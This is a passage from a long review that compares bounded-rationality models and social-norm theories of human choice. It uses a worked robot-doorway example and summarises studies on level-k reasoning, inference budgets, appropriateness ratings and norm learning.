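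Framing effects are even harder to reconcile with the model, because only the wording changes. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a hypothetical disease that was expected to kill 600. They told one group that the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the first. They told another group that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that there was a one-third chance that nobody would die under the second. The programmes were the same, but only 22% of this group chose the first. A model based only on outcomes and their probabilities has to make the same prediction for both groups.

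Prospect theory replaces expected utility with a sum over the possible outcomes:

V = Σ w(p) × v(x)

Here x is a gain or loss measured from a reference point, such as what the person has now, and p is its probability. For gains, v(x) = x^a. For losses, v(x) = −λ × (−x)^a, and a λ above 1 means losses weigh more than gains of the same size. The function w raises small probabilities and lowers large ones.

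In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated a at 0.88 and λ at 2.25. With their estimate of w, an 80% chance of a gain counts as about 0.61, a 25% chance as 0.29 and a 20% chance as 0.26. If 3,000 for certain is worth 1, the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.78, so the theory predicts that people will choose the certain 3,000. In the second choice, the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.34 and the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.29, so the predicted preference reverses, as it did with real people. The theory explains the disease example by a change of reference point. Saving lives sounds like a gain, and people tend to avoid risk with gains. Deaths sound like losses, and people will often take a risk to avoid a certain loss.

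Modellers can combine the two theories by using prospect theory to calculate V and the noisy-rational formula to turn V into a probability. In the doorway example, if a collision counts twice as heavily, a factor chosen for simplicity, and everything else stays the same, the value of going falls from 0 to −5 and the person waits with probability 0.88.

### Steps of reasoning about other people

So far the person at the doorway has assumed that the robot is equally likely to go or wait. Level-k reasoning models where such beliefs come from. A level-0 person acts without thinking about anyone else, usually at random. A level-1 person expects others to be at level 0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 person expects others to be at level 1, and so on.

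*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports the original experiments with the number-guessing game that researchers have since given to language models. Nagel seated 15 to 18 people in a classroom and offered the winner 20 Deutschmarks, about $13. If the target is a fraction p of the average and level-0 players average 50, a player who reasons n steps should pick 50 × pⁿ. When p is a half, the player should pick 25 after one step, 12.5 after two and about 6 after three.

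First-round guesses clustered around these numbers more than chance would explain. When p was a half or two-thirds, almost half the guesses were close to one or two steps, and nobody picked the equilibrium, 0. Only 6% to 10% of guesses were at three steps or more, including in a third version where p was four-thirds.

A player with a low step count may still be able to reason further. Someone might see that 0 is the equilibrium, doubt that the others will, and sensibly pick 13. A two-player version of the game avoids this problem because, when p is below 1, the lower guess always wins, so 0 is a safe choice whatever the other player thinks. People who played such games repeatedly still moved towards 0 mainly by seeing results and adjusting, rather than by working it out. So at least part of the limit seems to be in people's own reasoning.

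Nagel also had each group play four rounds. Guesses fell from round to round, but the most common number of reasoning steps, counted from the previous round's average, stayed at two. She concluded that people were learning by adjusting their guesses in whichever direction would have been better in the previous round, rather than by reasoning more deeply.

An extra step of reasoning changes a guess by a few points, but at the doorway it reverses the choice. This table adds level-k beliefs to the noisy-rational person with β = 0.2, whose level-0 partner goes half the time:

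| Person's steps of reasoning | Expects the robot to go with probability | Goes with probability | Robot's best response | Robot's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | Go | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.60 | Wait | 6.0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.17 | Go | 6.6 |

A one-step person is cautious and usually waits, while a two-step person expects the robot to be cautious and usually goes. If the robot goes because it expects a one-step person but meets a two-step person, its expected reward is −1.9. A robot that relied on this model would therefore need to know whether the person's number of steps was odd or even, which seems hard to learn about a stranger.

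### The matrix-game study

Most tests of these models have used small collections of games that researchers picked by hand, so a model might do well only because the games suited it. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) instead used 1,208 games generated by a computer. In each game, two players had two options each, with payoffs from 1 to 50 points. Because the two players can face different payoffs, the games gave 2,416 decision problems.

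The researchers collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in the United States. Each person played 20 games, each with a new partner, and saw no results until the end. They earned $2 plus up to 50 cents from one randomly chosen game. The data therefore show how people play a game the first time they see it, a situation similar to that of two strangers meeting at a doorway.

For each game, the models predicted what share of people would choose each option. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this from the payoffs, with no theory of how people choose. They scored the other models by "completeness", meaning how much of the network's improvement over random guessing each one achieved. They fitted the models to some games and tested them on others.

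| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 22% |
| One step of reasoning, noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Two steps, noise, risk aversion and a separate estimate of the other player's noise | 86% |
| One step and risk aversion, with noise that varies by game | 91% |
| Two steps and risk aversion, with both players' noise varying by game | 96% |
| As above, with a mix of reasoning depths that also varies by game | 97% |

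The equilibrium model, at 22%, is even weaker when judged by mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. It did worse than putting every choice at 50% (0.163 against 0.088), according to the fuller results in the study's preprint (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024). Equilibrium predictions tend to be 0% or 100%, while people's choices are rarely so one-sided.

The jump from 22% to 82% is strong evidence for bounded rationality over perfect rationality, at least for games like these. Deeper reasoning helped less than one might expect. In the preprint, models with noise alone got slightly worse, dropping from 77.5% to 75%, as the number of reasoning steps rose from one to three. A second step helped only when the model allowed people to misjudge how erratic the other player was.

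The rest of the improvement came from letting the noise vary from game to game. Zhu and colleagues think this variation reflects how difficult each game is. They built an index of game complexity using only features of the payoffs, such as how many steps of reasoning it takes to reach an equilibrium and how awkward the trade-offs between the options are. Noise was lower in games with an equilibrium that gave both players their highest possible payoff. In a preregistered follow-up with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, players took longer over games with a higher index (a correlation of 0.23) and felt less sure of their choices (0.24). These correlations are statistically clear but small, so much of people's hesitation must come from things the index doesn't measure.

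### Limited planning

A person makes one choice at the doorway or in a matrix game, but longer tasks require planning, and the difficulty of finding a good plan is separate from how good the plan is. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that the noisy-rational formula ignores this difficulty. They imagine someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one and walks to the orange star when it is easy to find. In another maze, the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to work out, and the person settles for the blue one. The formula predicts the same behaviour in both mazes because the true values haven't changed.

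Their own model gives each person an inference budget, which is the number of steps of computation they carry out before acting. The probability of an action is then

P(a) = Σ P(b) × P(a | planning stops after b steps)

where the sum covers all possible budgets b. The modeller first chooses a planning method that improves its answer step by step and can stop at any point. One long run of the method then gives the predictions for all the shorter budgets too, so the researchers can estimate people's budgets from recorded behaviour without much extra computation.

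They tried this in three tasks. In the first, simulated agents with different budgets walked through mazes with five exits. The second used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. Here the budget is the number of times the speaker and listener reason about each other. Such reasoning might lead a speaker to call a purple patch "blue" because another patch is also purple. The third task was to predict moves in online chess games.

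| Task | Inference-budget model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze: next move of a simulated agent | 44% | 20% (noisy-rational) |
| Colour game: which colour the speaker meant, with players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% (noisy-rational) |
| Colour game, with rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% (noisy-rational) |
| Chess: next move, with players grouped by rating | 44.17% | 43.77% (fixed amount of search, varying reliance on it) |

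The maze result is the least informative, because the simulated agents had limited budgets of the kind in the model. It shows that the method works when the theory is true. With real people, the advantage is tiny in chess, and the two models are about equal in the colour game.

The estimated budgets are more interesting than the accuracy figures. In chess, budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and when players had more time for each move. According to the model, the least successful pairs in the colour game named colours literally, while the more successful pairs sometimes allowed for how the listener would interpret a word. Jacob and colleagues had not built any of these patterns into the model. A value of β gives designers only an overall error rate, whereas they can use a budget to identify what might reduce the errors, such as giving the person more time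 to think or pointing out the first step of the route.

### Faulty memory and mistaken beliefs

A person can also plan well from false beliefs about the situation. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) give the example of someone who has forgotten where they last used their phone and searches several unlikely places for it. The search looks irrational to anyone who knows where the phone is, but it makes sense given what the person remembers.

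The model has three stages. First, a memory process damages the record of what the person has seen. The person then forms beliefs from the damaged record by the ordinary rules of probability. Finally, they choose an action by the noisy-rational formula, using the value each action has under those beliefs. Because the errors start in memory, they follow a pattern rather than occurring at random.

In the doorway example, someone who remembers seeing the robot stop expects it to wait. Going is then worth 10 and waiting 0, so with β = 0.2 they go with probability 0.88. If they forget, and again think the robot is equally likely to go or wait, the probability falls to 0.27. Their goals and β are the same in both cases, but the change in belief means the robot should wait if they remember and go first if they forget.

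Zhu, Katt and Kaski tested the model on a T-shaped maze. A simulated person had to look at an object in a room at the bottom, then walk to whichever end of the top corridor held a matching object. At each time step, the person had a fixed chance of forgetting each sighting of the object. With no forgetting, they looked once and went straight to the correct end. At a forgetting rate of 40%, they stayed to collect more sightings, and at 70% they forgot on the way and went back to check. When they forgot everything immediately, they guessed without looking.

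The researchers then tried to infer the forgetting rate from actions alone. They drew the true rate from eleven values between 0 and 1 and updated their estimate after each action. The error had fallen by 90% by step 45 and averaged about 0.009 after 100 steps. Early on, the method could not always distinguish similar rates, because people with different limits often do the same thing. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, both 0.4 and 0.6 remained plausible for a while.

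A simulated assistant that used these estimates learned to leave alone people with good memories. It gave more reminders and advice to moderately forgetful people, and mostly told the most forgetful people directly where to go, since they would soon forget a reminder.

No real people took part in the study. The researchers also gave their method the layout of the maze and the form of the forgetting process, so it had to find only one number. They acknowledge that their simple memory model is probably too crude for realistic behaviour. The study therefore shows that an agent could learn a person's memory limit quickly if the memory model were right, but not whether that model is right for anyone.

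### How much freedom the models have

Each addition so far corrects an error in a simpler model. Prospect theory handles reversals and framing, level-k reasoning adds beliefs about other people, and budgets and memory explain why some choices are harder than others. The drawback is that a modeller now has many more parameters to adjust.

The basic noisy-rational model makes at least one firm prediction, that people will choose the better of two options at least as often as the worse one. Once the modeller can also choose the reference point, how the person weighs probabilities, how many steps ahead they think and what they have forgotten, it becomes hard to name a choice that would count against the theory. A modeller who sees only that the person at the doorway went could explain it by saying that they thought two steps ahead, remembered that the robot had stopped, or made a random error.

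The matrix-game study shows this on a larger scale. The model that scored 82% has a handful of adjustable numbers that are the same for every game. The models that scored 96% and 97% use neural networks, each with roughly 180,000 adjustable weights, to set the noise for each game. Testing on games left out of the fitting guards against a model that has memorised the data, but it doesn't show that the quantity the networks adjust is a limit on people's thinking.

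One reason for doubt is that the models in the study assume people care only about their own payoffs. If someone gives up points so that the other player gets more, the models can treat this only as noise or a mistaken belief. Inequality, meaning how far the player's best possible payoff exceeded the other player's, had the largest weight in the complexity index in the preprint by Zhu and colleagues. People's choices looked noisier when they stood to win more than their partner. Unequal games may be harder to think about, but some people may also have held back because taking more seemed unfair. Zhu and colleagues included inequality partly because concern for others might affect choices, but their measure of noise doesn't separate this concern from difficulty.

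### Testing a limit in another task

Supporters of bounded rationality can reply that a real limit belongs to the person and should carry over between tasks. A forgetful person should forget what the robot did as well as where they left their phone. If researchers measure the limit in one task and hold it constant in a second, they can't adjust it to fit the second task's results.

The matrix-game study includes a modest version of this test. The researchers fitted their models to the main experiment, then used them to predict a follow-up with new games and new people. The two-step model with fixed parameters explained 81% of the variation between games, about the same as in the original data. The most flexible model explained 91%, the neural network 92% and equilibrium play 26%. The fitted limits therefore applied beyond the first set of games. But people were still choosing between two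 rows in a table of payoffs, and the predictions were about the average person.

The same study also makes the reply harder to defend. If noise varies so much between games, a β measured in one task will be wrong in another unless the modeller can correct for difficulty. Researchers can attempt this correction with the complexity index, which they can calculate before anyone plays. In the preprint, the index accounts for about a third of the variation in noise between games. The chess budgets raise the same problem because they changed with the opponent and the time available, although they changed in the direction one would expect of a real limit.

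A stricter test would follow individuals across tasks. Researchers could measure how quickly each person forgets in an ordinary memory test, then use that rate, with no further fitting, to predict how often the same person goes back to check something in a maze or a shared kitchen. Jacob and colleagues estimated budgets for groups of players within a single game, and Zhu, Katt and Kaski used only simulated people, so neither study did this. If the forgetting rates failed to predict the checking, forgetting as the model describes it would be a poor explanation of it, even if the model could be fitted to the data afterwards.

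## Social norms: people as followers of shared rules

A forgetful person who searches the same room twice is still pursuing a goal, but researchers who study social norms doubt that people start from a goal in much of everyday life. On their view, someone carrying a box towards a doorway usually recognises a familiar kind of situation and does what people in that position do, rather than comparing the value of going with the value of waiting.

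The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen gave this contrast its usual names, the logic of anticipated consequences and the logic of appropriateness (*The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, 1998). Someone who follows the first asks what each action would lead to and which result they prefer. Someone who follows the second asks what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in that situation. Olsen and March write in *The logic of appropriateness* (2004) that people follow rules of appropriateness because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate.

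The social norms view and bounded rationality depart from the standard model of a rational person in different ways. In *Beyond Homo Economicus*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2000) separates two assumptions behind the economist's usual picture of a person: instrumental rationality, or skill in choosing means to ends, and self-interest. Models of limited memory or foresight relax the assumption of instrumental rationality. Norm theorists reject the assumption of self-interest, and many also deny that people mainly choose by comparing outcomes.

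### What makes a rule a social norm

Lewis's conventions are the simplest kind of shared rule, because people want to conform whenever others do. Anderson accepts that this explains driving on the right, but she thinks it explains few other norms, because most social rules give somebody a reason to cheat. A person in a hurry, for example, gains by jumping a queue even if everyone else waits.

Elster's *Social Norms and Economic Theory* (1989) defines norms as rules that are not aimed at outcomes. Rational advice has the form "if you want Y, do X", whereas the simplest norms have the form "do X" or "don't do X". In one of his examples, friends all insist on helping with the dishes, although the crowded kitchen slows them down. Elster treats norms as tendencies in how people feel and behave, and distinguishes them from habits, which people can break without guilt, and from private rules, which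 nobody else shares.

In *The Grammar of Society* (2005), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough members of a group know and would prefer to follow if they held two beliefs. The first is an empirical expectation, that enough other people follow the rule. The second is a normative expectation, that enough other people think one should follow it and may punish those who don't. A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it, as when everyone at a bus stop would queue if the others did.

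Anderson defines a social norm as a standard that a group shares and its members regard as binding. It need not be moral, and she gives fashion as an example. Following the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, she traces the binding force to joint commitment. A child may do her chores because she sees herself as part of a family that runs a household together. She needs no payment or praise, though her commitment depends on the others doing their share.

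More recently, a group at Google DeepMind and several universities defined norms by other people's reactions. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) call behaviour normative when a widespread convention of approving or disapproving encourages it. These reactions, which they call sanctions, range from a frown to a prison sentence.

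A robot's designer would have to look for different evidence depending on the definition:

| Account | Why people follow the rule | Evidence to look for at the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | It is the best thing to do if others follow it | Carriers go first, and everyone expects them to |
| Elster | They feel that it is the thing to do | People are embarrassed or indignant when someone breaks it |
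| Bicchieri | They prefer to, given what they expect of others | People's beliefs about what others do and approve of |
| Anderson | They accept it as members of a group | People give the rule itself as their reason |
| Leibo and colleagues | Precedent and sanctions make it the likely thing to do | Bystanders regularly disapprove when someone breaks it |

Suppose carriers always go first at some doorway but nobody would object if one waited. Lewis could count that as a convention, but it is hard to call it a norm on the other accounts.

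The choice also affects what a robot should expect after it has broken a norm. In Bicchieri's account, people follow norms conditionally, only while they have the right expectations about others. If robots regularly push ahead of people with loads, conditional followers may stop relying on the rule, and a robot that learned it last month would have an out-of-date model of its partners.

### Whether fear of disapproval is enough

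A critic might say that people who follow norms are still optimisers, because they comply to avoid punishment. If so, a designer could subtract the expected punishment from the payoff for breaking a norm and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

Anderson gives several reasons why this can't be the whole explanation. Punishing people is a burden to the punisher, so a self-interested person would leave it to others. If people punish because they fear being punished themselves, somebody must punish those who fail to punish, and so on without end. In practice, people rarely punish others for failing to punish, and some norms discourage enforcement, since it is rude to point out rudeness. Anderson also cites research on Swiss taxpayers, in which neither the chance of detection nor the size of the penalty predicted how much tax people evaded.

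One reply is that disapproval takes no effort, because people feel it automatically. The economist Robert Sugden asks why passengers on a crowded train don't take the seat of someone who has gone to the toilet. He answers that the other passengers would all resent it. Anderson responds that a passenger who shares this attitude should also disapprove of taking the seat themselves, and that this alone could stop them. In her view, people already have a motive to follow the rule because they accept it, and sanctions add to that motive.

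Leibo and colleagues rely on sanctions without needing an endless chain of punishers. In their theory, people punish because they copy how they have seen others react, not because punishing benefits them. Disapproval therefore spreads by precedent, as the behaviour itself does.

Anderson's case against self-interest also rests on experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter that used real money. Participants playing firms offered wages that would have been unprofitable if workers had done only the enforceable minimum. Participants playing workers put in far more effort than that minimum, though less than the firms had asked for. These results are strong evidence against pure self-interest but weaker evidence for rule-following, because someone who just likes to repay generosity would behave the same way.

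### The doorway with a rule

Suppose the local rule is that whoever carries a load goes first, and people comply 90% of the time. The person at the doorway is carrying a load, so the probability p that they go is 0.9. If the robot waits, its expected reward is 10 × 0.9, or 9. If it goes, its expected reward is 10 − 20 × 0.9, or −8, so it should wait.

The basic noisy-rational model led to the opposite choice. With β at 0.2 and a person who thinks the robot is equally likely to go or wait, p was 0.27, and the robot did better by going. The payoffs are the same in both calculations, and only the load changes the prediction. If the robot has the load and the person's hands are empty, the noisy-rational model still gives a p of 0.27, but the norm model gives 0.1, so the robot should go, earning 8 instead of 1.

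Going when the person is following the rule is a much worse error than waiting for a noisy-rational person. The first error gets the robot −8 instead of 9, and the second gets it 2.7 instead of 4.6. A robot that can't tell which model is right should therefore wait unless it thinks the chance that the person is following the rule is below about 10%. All this assumes that people apply the rule to robots too.

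Several norms often apply at once, as when the robot arrives first but the person has the load. Suppose the person goes by the load rule with probability w and by "first come, first served" with probability 1 − w, and complies with the rule 90% of the time in either case. Then p is 0.1 + 0.8w, and the robot should wait if w is above about 29%, so it needs only a rough estimate of w.

Norm theorists offer little help in estimating those odds. Anderson compares reason to a judge who decides which group's rules have authority in a given context, instead of weighing one rule against another. That may describe people accurately, but a designer can't use it to predict which group's rules a person will treat as having authority.

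Having many rules to choose from creates a second problem, because an observer can name a norm that fits whatever the person does. If they went, they were following the load rule, and if they waited, they were letting the first arrival through or being polite. Choosing the norm afterwards is no better than choosing a convenient number of reasoning steps. The norm model becomes testable only if the designer fixes the rule beforehand. The load rule then predicts that people will behave differently if the other person carries the load and nothing else changes, which may turn out to be false.

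### Asking people what is appropriate

One way to identify the rule beforehand is to ask people what it is, but they may answer with their own opinion or with whatever makes them look good. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published a solution in 2013. Their participants read about a choice that someone else faced and rated each possible action on a four-point scale, from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. They earned a bonus only if their rating matched the one that most other participants gave, so they had an incentive to report the view they thought the group shared.

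The average rating of an action becomes a number N(a), which the modeller adds to the person's utility:

U(a) = V(a) + γ × N(a)

Here V(a) is the value of the action's outcomes, and γ measures how much the person cares about acting appropriately. The noisy-rational formula turns U into probabilities as before.

Krupka and Weber tested this on versions of the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. In one version the divider starts with all $10. In another each person starts with $5, and the divider can give money or take it. Both versions allow the same final divisions, so someone who cares only about the final amounts should choose the same division in each. The appropriateness ratings differed between the versions, and people's choices differed as the ratings predicted. The estimated importance of appropriateness relative to money was also fairly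 constant across experiments, so the researchers could use it to predict results in new ones. Because one group supplied the ratings and another made the choices, the results partly answer the complaint about explanations after the fact.

In the doorway example, suppose people rate going while carrying a load at +1 and waiting while carrying one at −1. The noisy-rational person valued waiting 5 points more than going. If γ is 8, the norm adds 16 points in favour of going, which puts going 11 points ahead. With β at 0.2, the person goes with probability 0.90, the compliance rate assumed above.

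The model also implies that people weigh the norm against other things. Suppose the robot approaches so fast that the person thinks there is a 0.9 probability it will go. Going is now worth −8 to them and waiting is worth 9. The norm's 16 points no longer cover this 17-point gap, and the person goes with probability 0.45.

Anderson objects to economists putting norms into the utility function, because this treats a norm as one more preference, which a large enough private gain can outweigh. She thinks that as long as a norm has authority for a person, their private preferences don't enter into the decision.

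The example of the fast robot doesn't settle this disagreement. Bicchieri would also expect fewer people to go, because they no longer expect the robot to respect the rule. A better test would make people give up more to comply without changing their expectations. Krupka and Weber's results favour a trade-off, at least for small sums, but the results describe groups. If some people stop complying when it costs them one dollar and others when it costs five, compliance will fall gradually across the group even though each person stops all at once.

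### Inferring the rules from behaviour

A robot can't survey people about every doorway, so it may have to learn the rules by watching. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that do this. The agents play a Markov game, in which several agents act at once, their actions together determine the next situation, and each agent has its own rewards. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add a list of possible norms to this game. A norm is a test that takes what an agent has done so far and returns 0 if it complied and 1 if it broke the rule. Prohibitions forbid an effect at all times, and obligations require an agent to achieve something within a set time after a trigger.

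Each agent holds a probability P(n) for every norm n on the list, which is its belief that everyone complies with that norm nearly all the time. It also has a built-in dislike C(n) of breaking norms. The agent then plans with an adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = reward − Σ P(n) × C(n) × (1 if the action breaks n, otherwise 0)

The agent learns P(n) by Bayes' rule. After it sees someone act,

new P(n) ∝ P(action | n) × old P(n)

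The learner finds P(action | n) by working out how valuable each action would be to the other party if n were in force, then applying the noisy-rational formula. An action that gives up reward for no visible reason is therefore evidence of a rule. The learner also assumes that the others are certain of the rules, so it doesn't have to work out what each of them believes.

A doorway robot could use the same rule. Suppose it starts with a 10% belief in the load rule and expects people with loads to go first 27% of the time if the rule doesn't hold. Each carrier who goes first multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.9 / 0.27, or about 3.3. The robot's belief rises to 27% after one such sighting, 55% after two, 80% after three and 98% after five. At 10%, going and waiting are almost equally good choices for the robot, so a single sighting makes waiting the better one. A carrier who waits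 divides the odds by about 7.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their learner in a simulated world where agents gather apples near a river that gradually gets polluted. Three experienced agents already followed five norms, such as one that required agents with the cleaner role to clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty. The learner chose among 68 possible norms. It acquired most of the five within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods, which learned habits from rewards and punishments, had needed millions of steps.

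But the learner also came to believe in many norms that nobody was following. By the end it had identified 83% of the norms in use, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were actually in use. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6% were. Some of the false beliefs came from coincidence. For example, the learner concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty, although the river never got that dirty because the cleaner kept cleaning it. Other false beliefs arose because the learner updated its belief in each norm separately, so evidence for one norm also counted for its near-duplicates.

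This is a measurable case of naming norms after the fact. With more observation, the share of correct beliefs fell from 47% a quarter of the way through to 32% at the end. A robot with the same fault would treat people's accidental habits as duties. At a doorway, this might only slow the robot down, but it could also lead the robot to expect people to obey rules they have never heard of.

The learner also missed a real norm, that farmers must pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. The learner took these failures as a sign that there was no rule, so its average confidence in the norm reached only 0.4. People easily tell a failure to follow a rule from the absence of one, as when they still assume there is a timetable after a train runs late.

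In further simulations, newcomers with no knowledge of the norms replaced older agents that died. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations did not reliably survive with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because newcomers saw few examples. Groups that started without norms could also agree on some, though many were useless. All the agents were programs designed to prefer following rules, so the study shows how shared rules could be learned and kept, but not whether people learn them this way.

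The useless norms suggest that designers can't always deduce a rule from its benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* makes a similar point about people, citing Elster. Even if a norm serves some social goal, that is usually not why it arose.

### How two people settle on a rule

When strangers meet in a new situation, there may be no rule to infer. Yu and Thompson (2024), in *People balance joint reward, fairness and complexity to develop social norms*, watched 144 pairs of people create one. The two players each chose a parking space, without communicating, over 12 rounds. There were two orange spaces and two purple ones. If both players chose the same colour they paid a discounted price, and if they chose the same space they paid a high one. The researchers gave each pair one of three price lists:

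| Discounted prices, orange | Discounted prices, purple | What the pairs did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 8 and 13 | Nearly all kept to one orange space each |
| 10 and 10 | 1 and 13 | Fixed orange spaces were still the most common pattern, but more pairs found no pattern |
| 10 and 10 | 8 and 1 | Fixed purple spaces were much more common than with the other lists |

With the second list, the purple spaces cost the pair 14 in total and the orange ones 20. If each player always used the same purple space, the pair would save money, but one player would pay 13 times as much as the other. Taking turns at the cheap space would save money and be fair, but few pairs did it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists had suggested as early as 1959 that people adopt such rules to avoid repeated bargaining. With the third list, where the gap between the players' prices was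 smaller, more pairs accepted unequal prices to get the lower total.

Yu and Thompson modelled the players as choosing among joint plans, which set out what both would do over several rounds. A plan gains points for the pair's total reward and for equal shares, and loses points for complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that would generate it. The noisy-rational formula makes higher-scoring plans more probable. On pairs left out of the fitting, the average distance between predicted and observed patterns was 0.14, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance was 0.63 for a version without complexity and 0.57 for a version with complexity alone.

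A model with three adjustable numbers might fit almost any behaviour and so predict nothing. To test this, the researchers generated 1,000 random sets of results and fitted the model to each. The average distance between the model and the random results was 0.32, and the real data were among the closest 1%. Few studies of norms or bounded rationality include such a check.

It is less clear that the pairs developed social norms. The researchers counted any consistent pattern that lasted at least two rounds, and their main analysis used the final four. They didn't measure whether players thought their partner ought to keep to the pattern, or resented a partner who broke it. By Bicchieri's or Anderson's definition, these patterns are closer to conventions. The model also treats the players as optimisers who dislike complicated plans, so its success doesn't support the idea that people follow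 rules regardless of outcomes.

### Completing a pattern

Leibo and colleagues defend that idea and go further than the other norm theorists. In their theory, the brain contains something like a language model, which has learned from a lifetime of culture to predict what comes next. People act by predicting what someone like them would do and then doing it, without needing a reward or a utility to maximise.

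The theory describes a decision as a sequence of text. The sequence starts with an observation, such as Alice seeing an apple and a banana on a table, followed by relevant memories, perhaps that she is hungry and likes apples. Given the question of what Alice does next, the network generates the answer that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that a friend asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. She doesn't need to remember a rule against eating the plate to avoid doing so, because her knowledge about plates is already part of the network.

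To act appropriately, a person asks March and Olsen's three questions about the situation, themselves and what such a person does. To act rationally in the economist's sense, they ask what their options are, what would follow from each and which has the highest expected value. Leibo and colleagues regard asking the second set of questions as a norm of particular communities. Economists learn it in training, and a journal will reject a paper that ignores it. Leibo and colleagues contrast this norm with the skill of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, whose bows provide most of the meat in their diet. Expert makers didn't know some of the trade-offs in the design, and most explained their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way or that the elders had taught it.

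The theory also distinguishes explicit norms from implicit ones. Explicit norms are rules that people can put into words and have to call to mind. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand in conversation, have become part of the network through repetition. People follow them quickly and often can't explain them.

A robot could use the theory by giving a language model a description of the doorway, the person and the load, and asking it many times what the person does next. The robot would estimate p as the share of answers in which the person goes. This method needs no payoffs and no list of candidate rules, which is an advantage over the other two methods.

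### Is this a simpler theory?

Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory explains everything that rational-choice theories explain, but with fewer assumptions. A rational-choice theorist has to assume that people maximise something and then specify what they maximise in each context. The pattern-completion theory has a single mechanism, so it is simpler and should be preferred if both explain the same facts.

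The count depends on what is included. At the doorway, the noisy-rational model requires the payoffs, the person's belief about the robot and β. A language model contains billions of learned numbers. Leibo and colleagues could fairly reply that the culture the model learned from has already fixed those numbers, so nobody picks them to suit the doorway, whereas economists choose their utilities by hand. But the modeller still decides which memories to include, which questions to ask and how to word them. In the example of Alice, one extra memory changes her choice. The researchers also leave open how the network learns. Learning to predict normally involves minimising errors, so training may reintroduce some quantity to optimise.

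The claim that the theory explains the same facts is even weaker. Leibo and colleagues describe how their theory would account for known findings, but they don't compare its predictions with a rival's on the same data. They conjecture that established norms will persist in a population and that newcomers will adopt them. It is also disputed whether a single mechanism is enough. Leibo, Levine and colleagues say in *I Know I Should* (2025) that it is still unclear whether people's competence with norms comes from general learning or from mechanisms dedicated to norms.

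Some evidence exists on how well language models stand in for people, but it is mixed. In the gambling study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o predicted much more rational choices than people made when it was told to reason step by step. A defender of the pattern-completion theory could say that this instruction led the model to use the economist's list of questions instead of March and Olsen's. That may be true, but if the modeller can switch lists after every wrong prediction, no prediction will count against the theory. The claim that the theory is more parsimonious is so far unproven.

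The theory can be tested. Distraction should make people break explicit norms more often, but not implicit ones. Suppose a building has a rule about doorways. People who learned it this morning should break it more often while memorising a phone number, but people who have followed it for years should hardly be affected. If distraction affected both groups equally, that would be evidence against the distinction between the two kinds of norm. The predicted result would also be consistent with bounded rationality, since someone with a limited memory would forget a new rule sooner than an old one.

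## Views that combine the two, and why choices alone may not separate them

Several researchers have argued that bounded rationality and social norms belong in the same theory, because people can't work out the consequences of every action and have good reason to follow norms, which they do partly to save themselves calculation. If that is right, an agent's model of its partner needs both, and it becomes harder to tell which of the two produced a given behaviour.

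### Learning from others without checking

Simon used bounded rationality to explain why people follow rules that put them at a disadvantage. In *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990), he describes a trait he calls docility, the disposition to learn from other people and accept what they teach. Docile people pick up useful skills, along with behaviour that earns them other people's support. They can't check most of what they learn. People avoid hot stoves without having touched one, and many believe that less cholesterol would be good for them without having reviewed the medical evidence. Checking every piece of advice would also cancel much of the benefit of taking it.

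A society can exploit this by teaching some rules that help others at the follower's expense, which Simon compares to a tax. His model counts children, because he wanted to show that such behaviour could survive natural selection. Let X be the number of children a person would otherwise have, d the extra children that docility brings, c the number lost by following costly rules, and B the number that everyone gains from other people's sacrifices. Then

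docile person: X + d − c + B

person who ignores teaching: X + B

Docile people have more children than others when the average number they gain from docility, d, is greater than the number they lose by following rules that disadvantage them, c. If d is 0.5 and c is 0.2, docile people average 0.3 more children and their share of the population grows. This depends on bounded rationality, because someone who could pick out the disadvantageous rules would keep d and avoid c. Simon suggests voting as an example. A single vote almost never changes an election, but a society that teaches voting as proper behaviour can get people to the polls with very little sacrifice from each of them.

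The model shows that norms requiring personal sacrifice could survive among people selected for their own success, but not that real norms arose this way. *Simon's Selection Theory* identifies a critical assumption, that social organisations know better than individuals. If people learned less from custom than they could find out for themselves, d would be negative and docility would die out.

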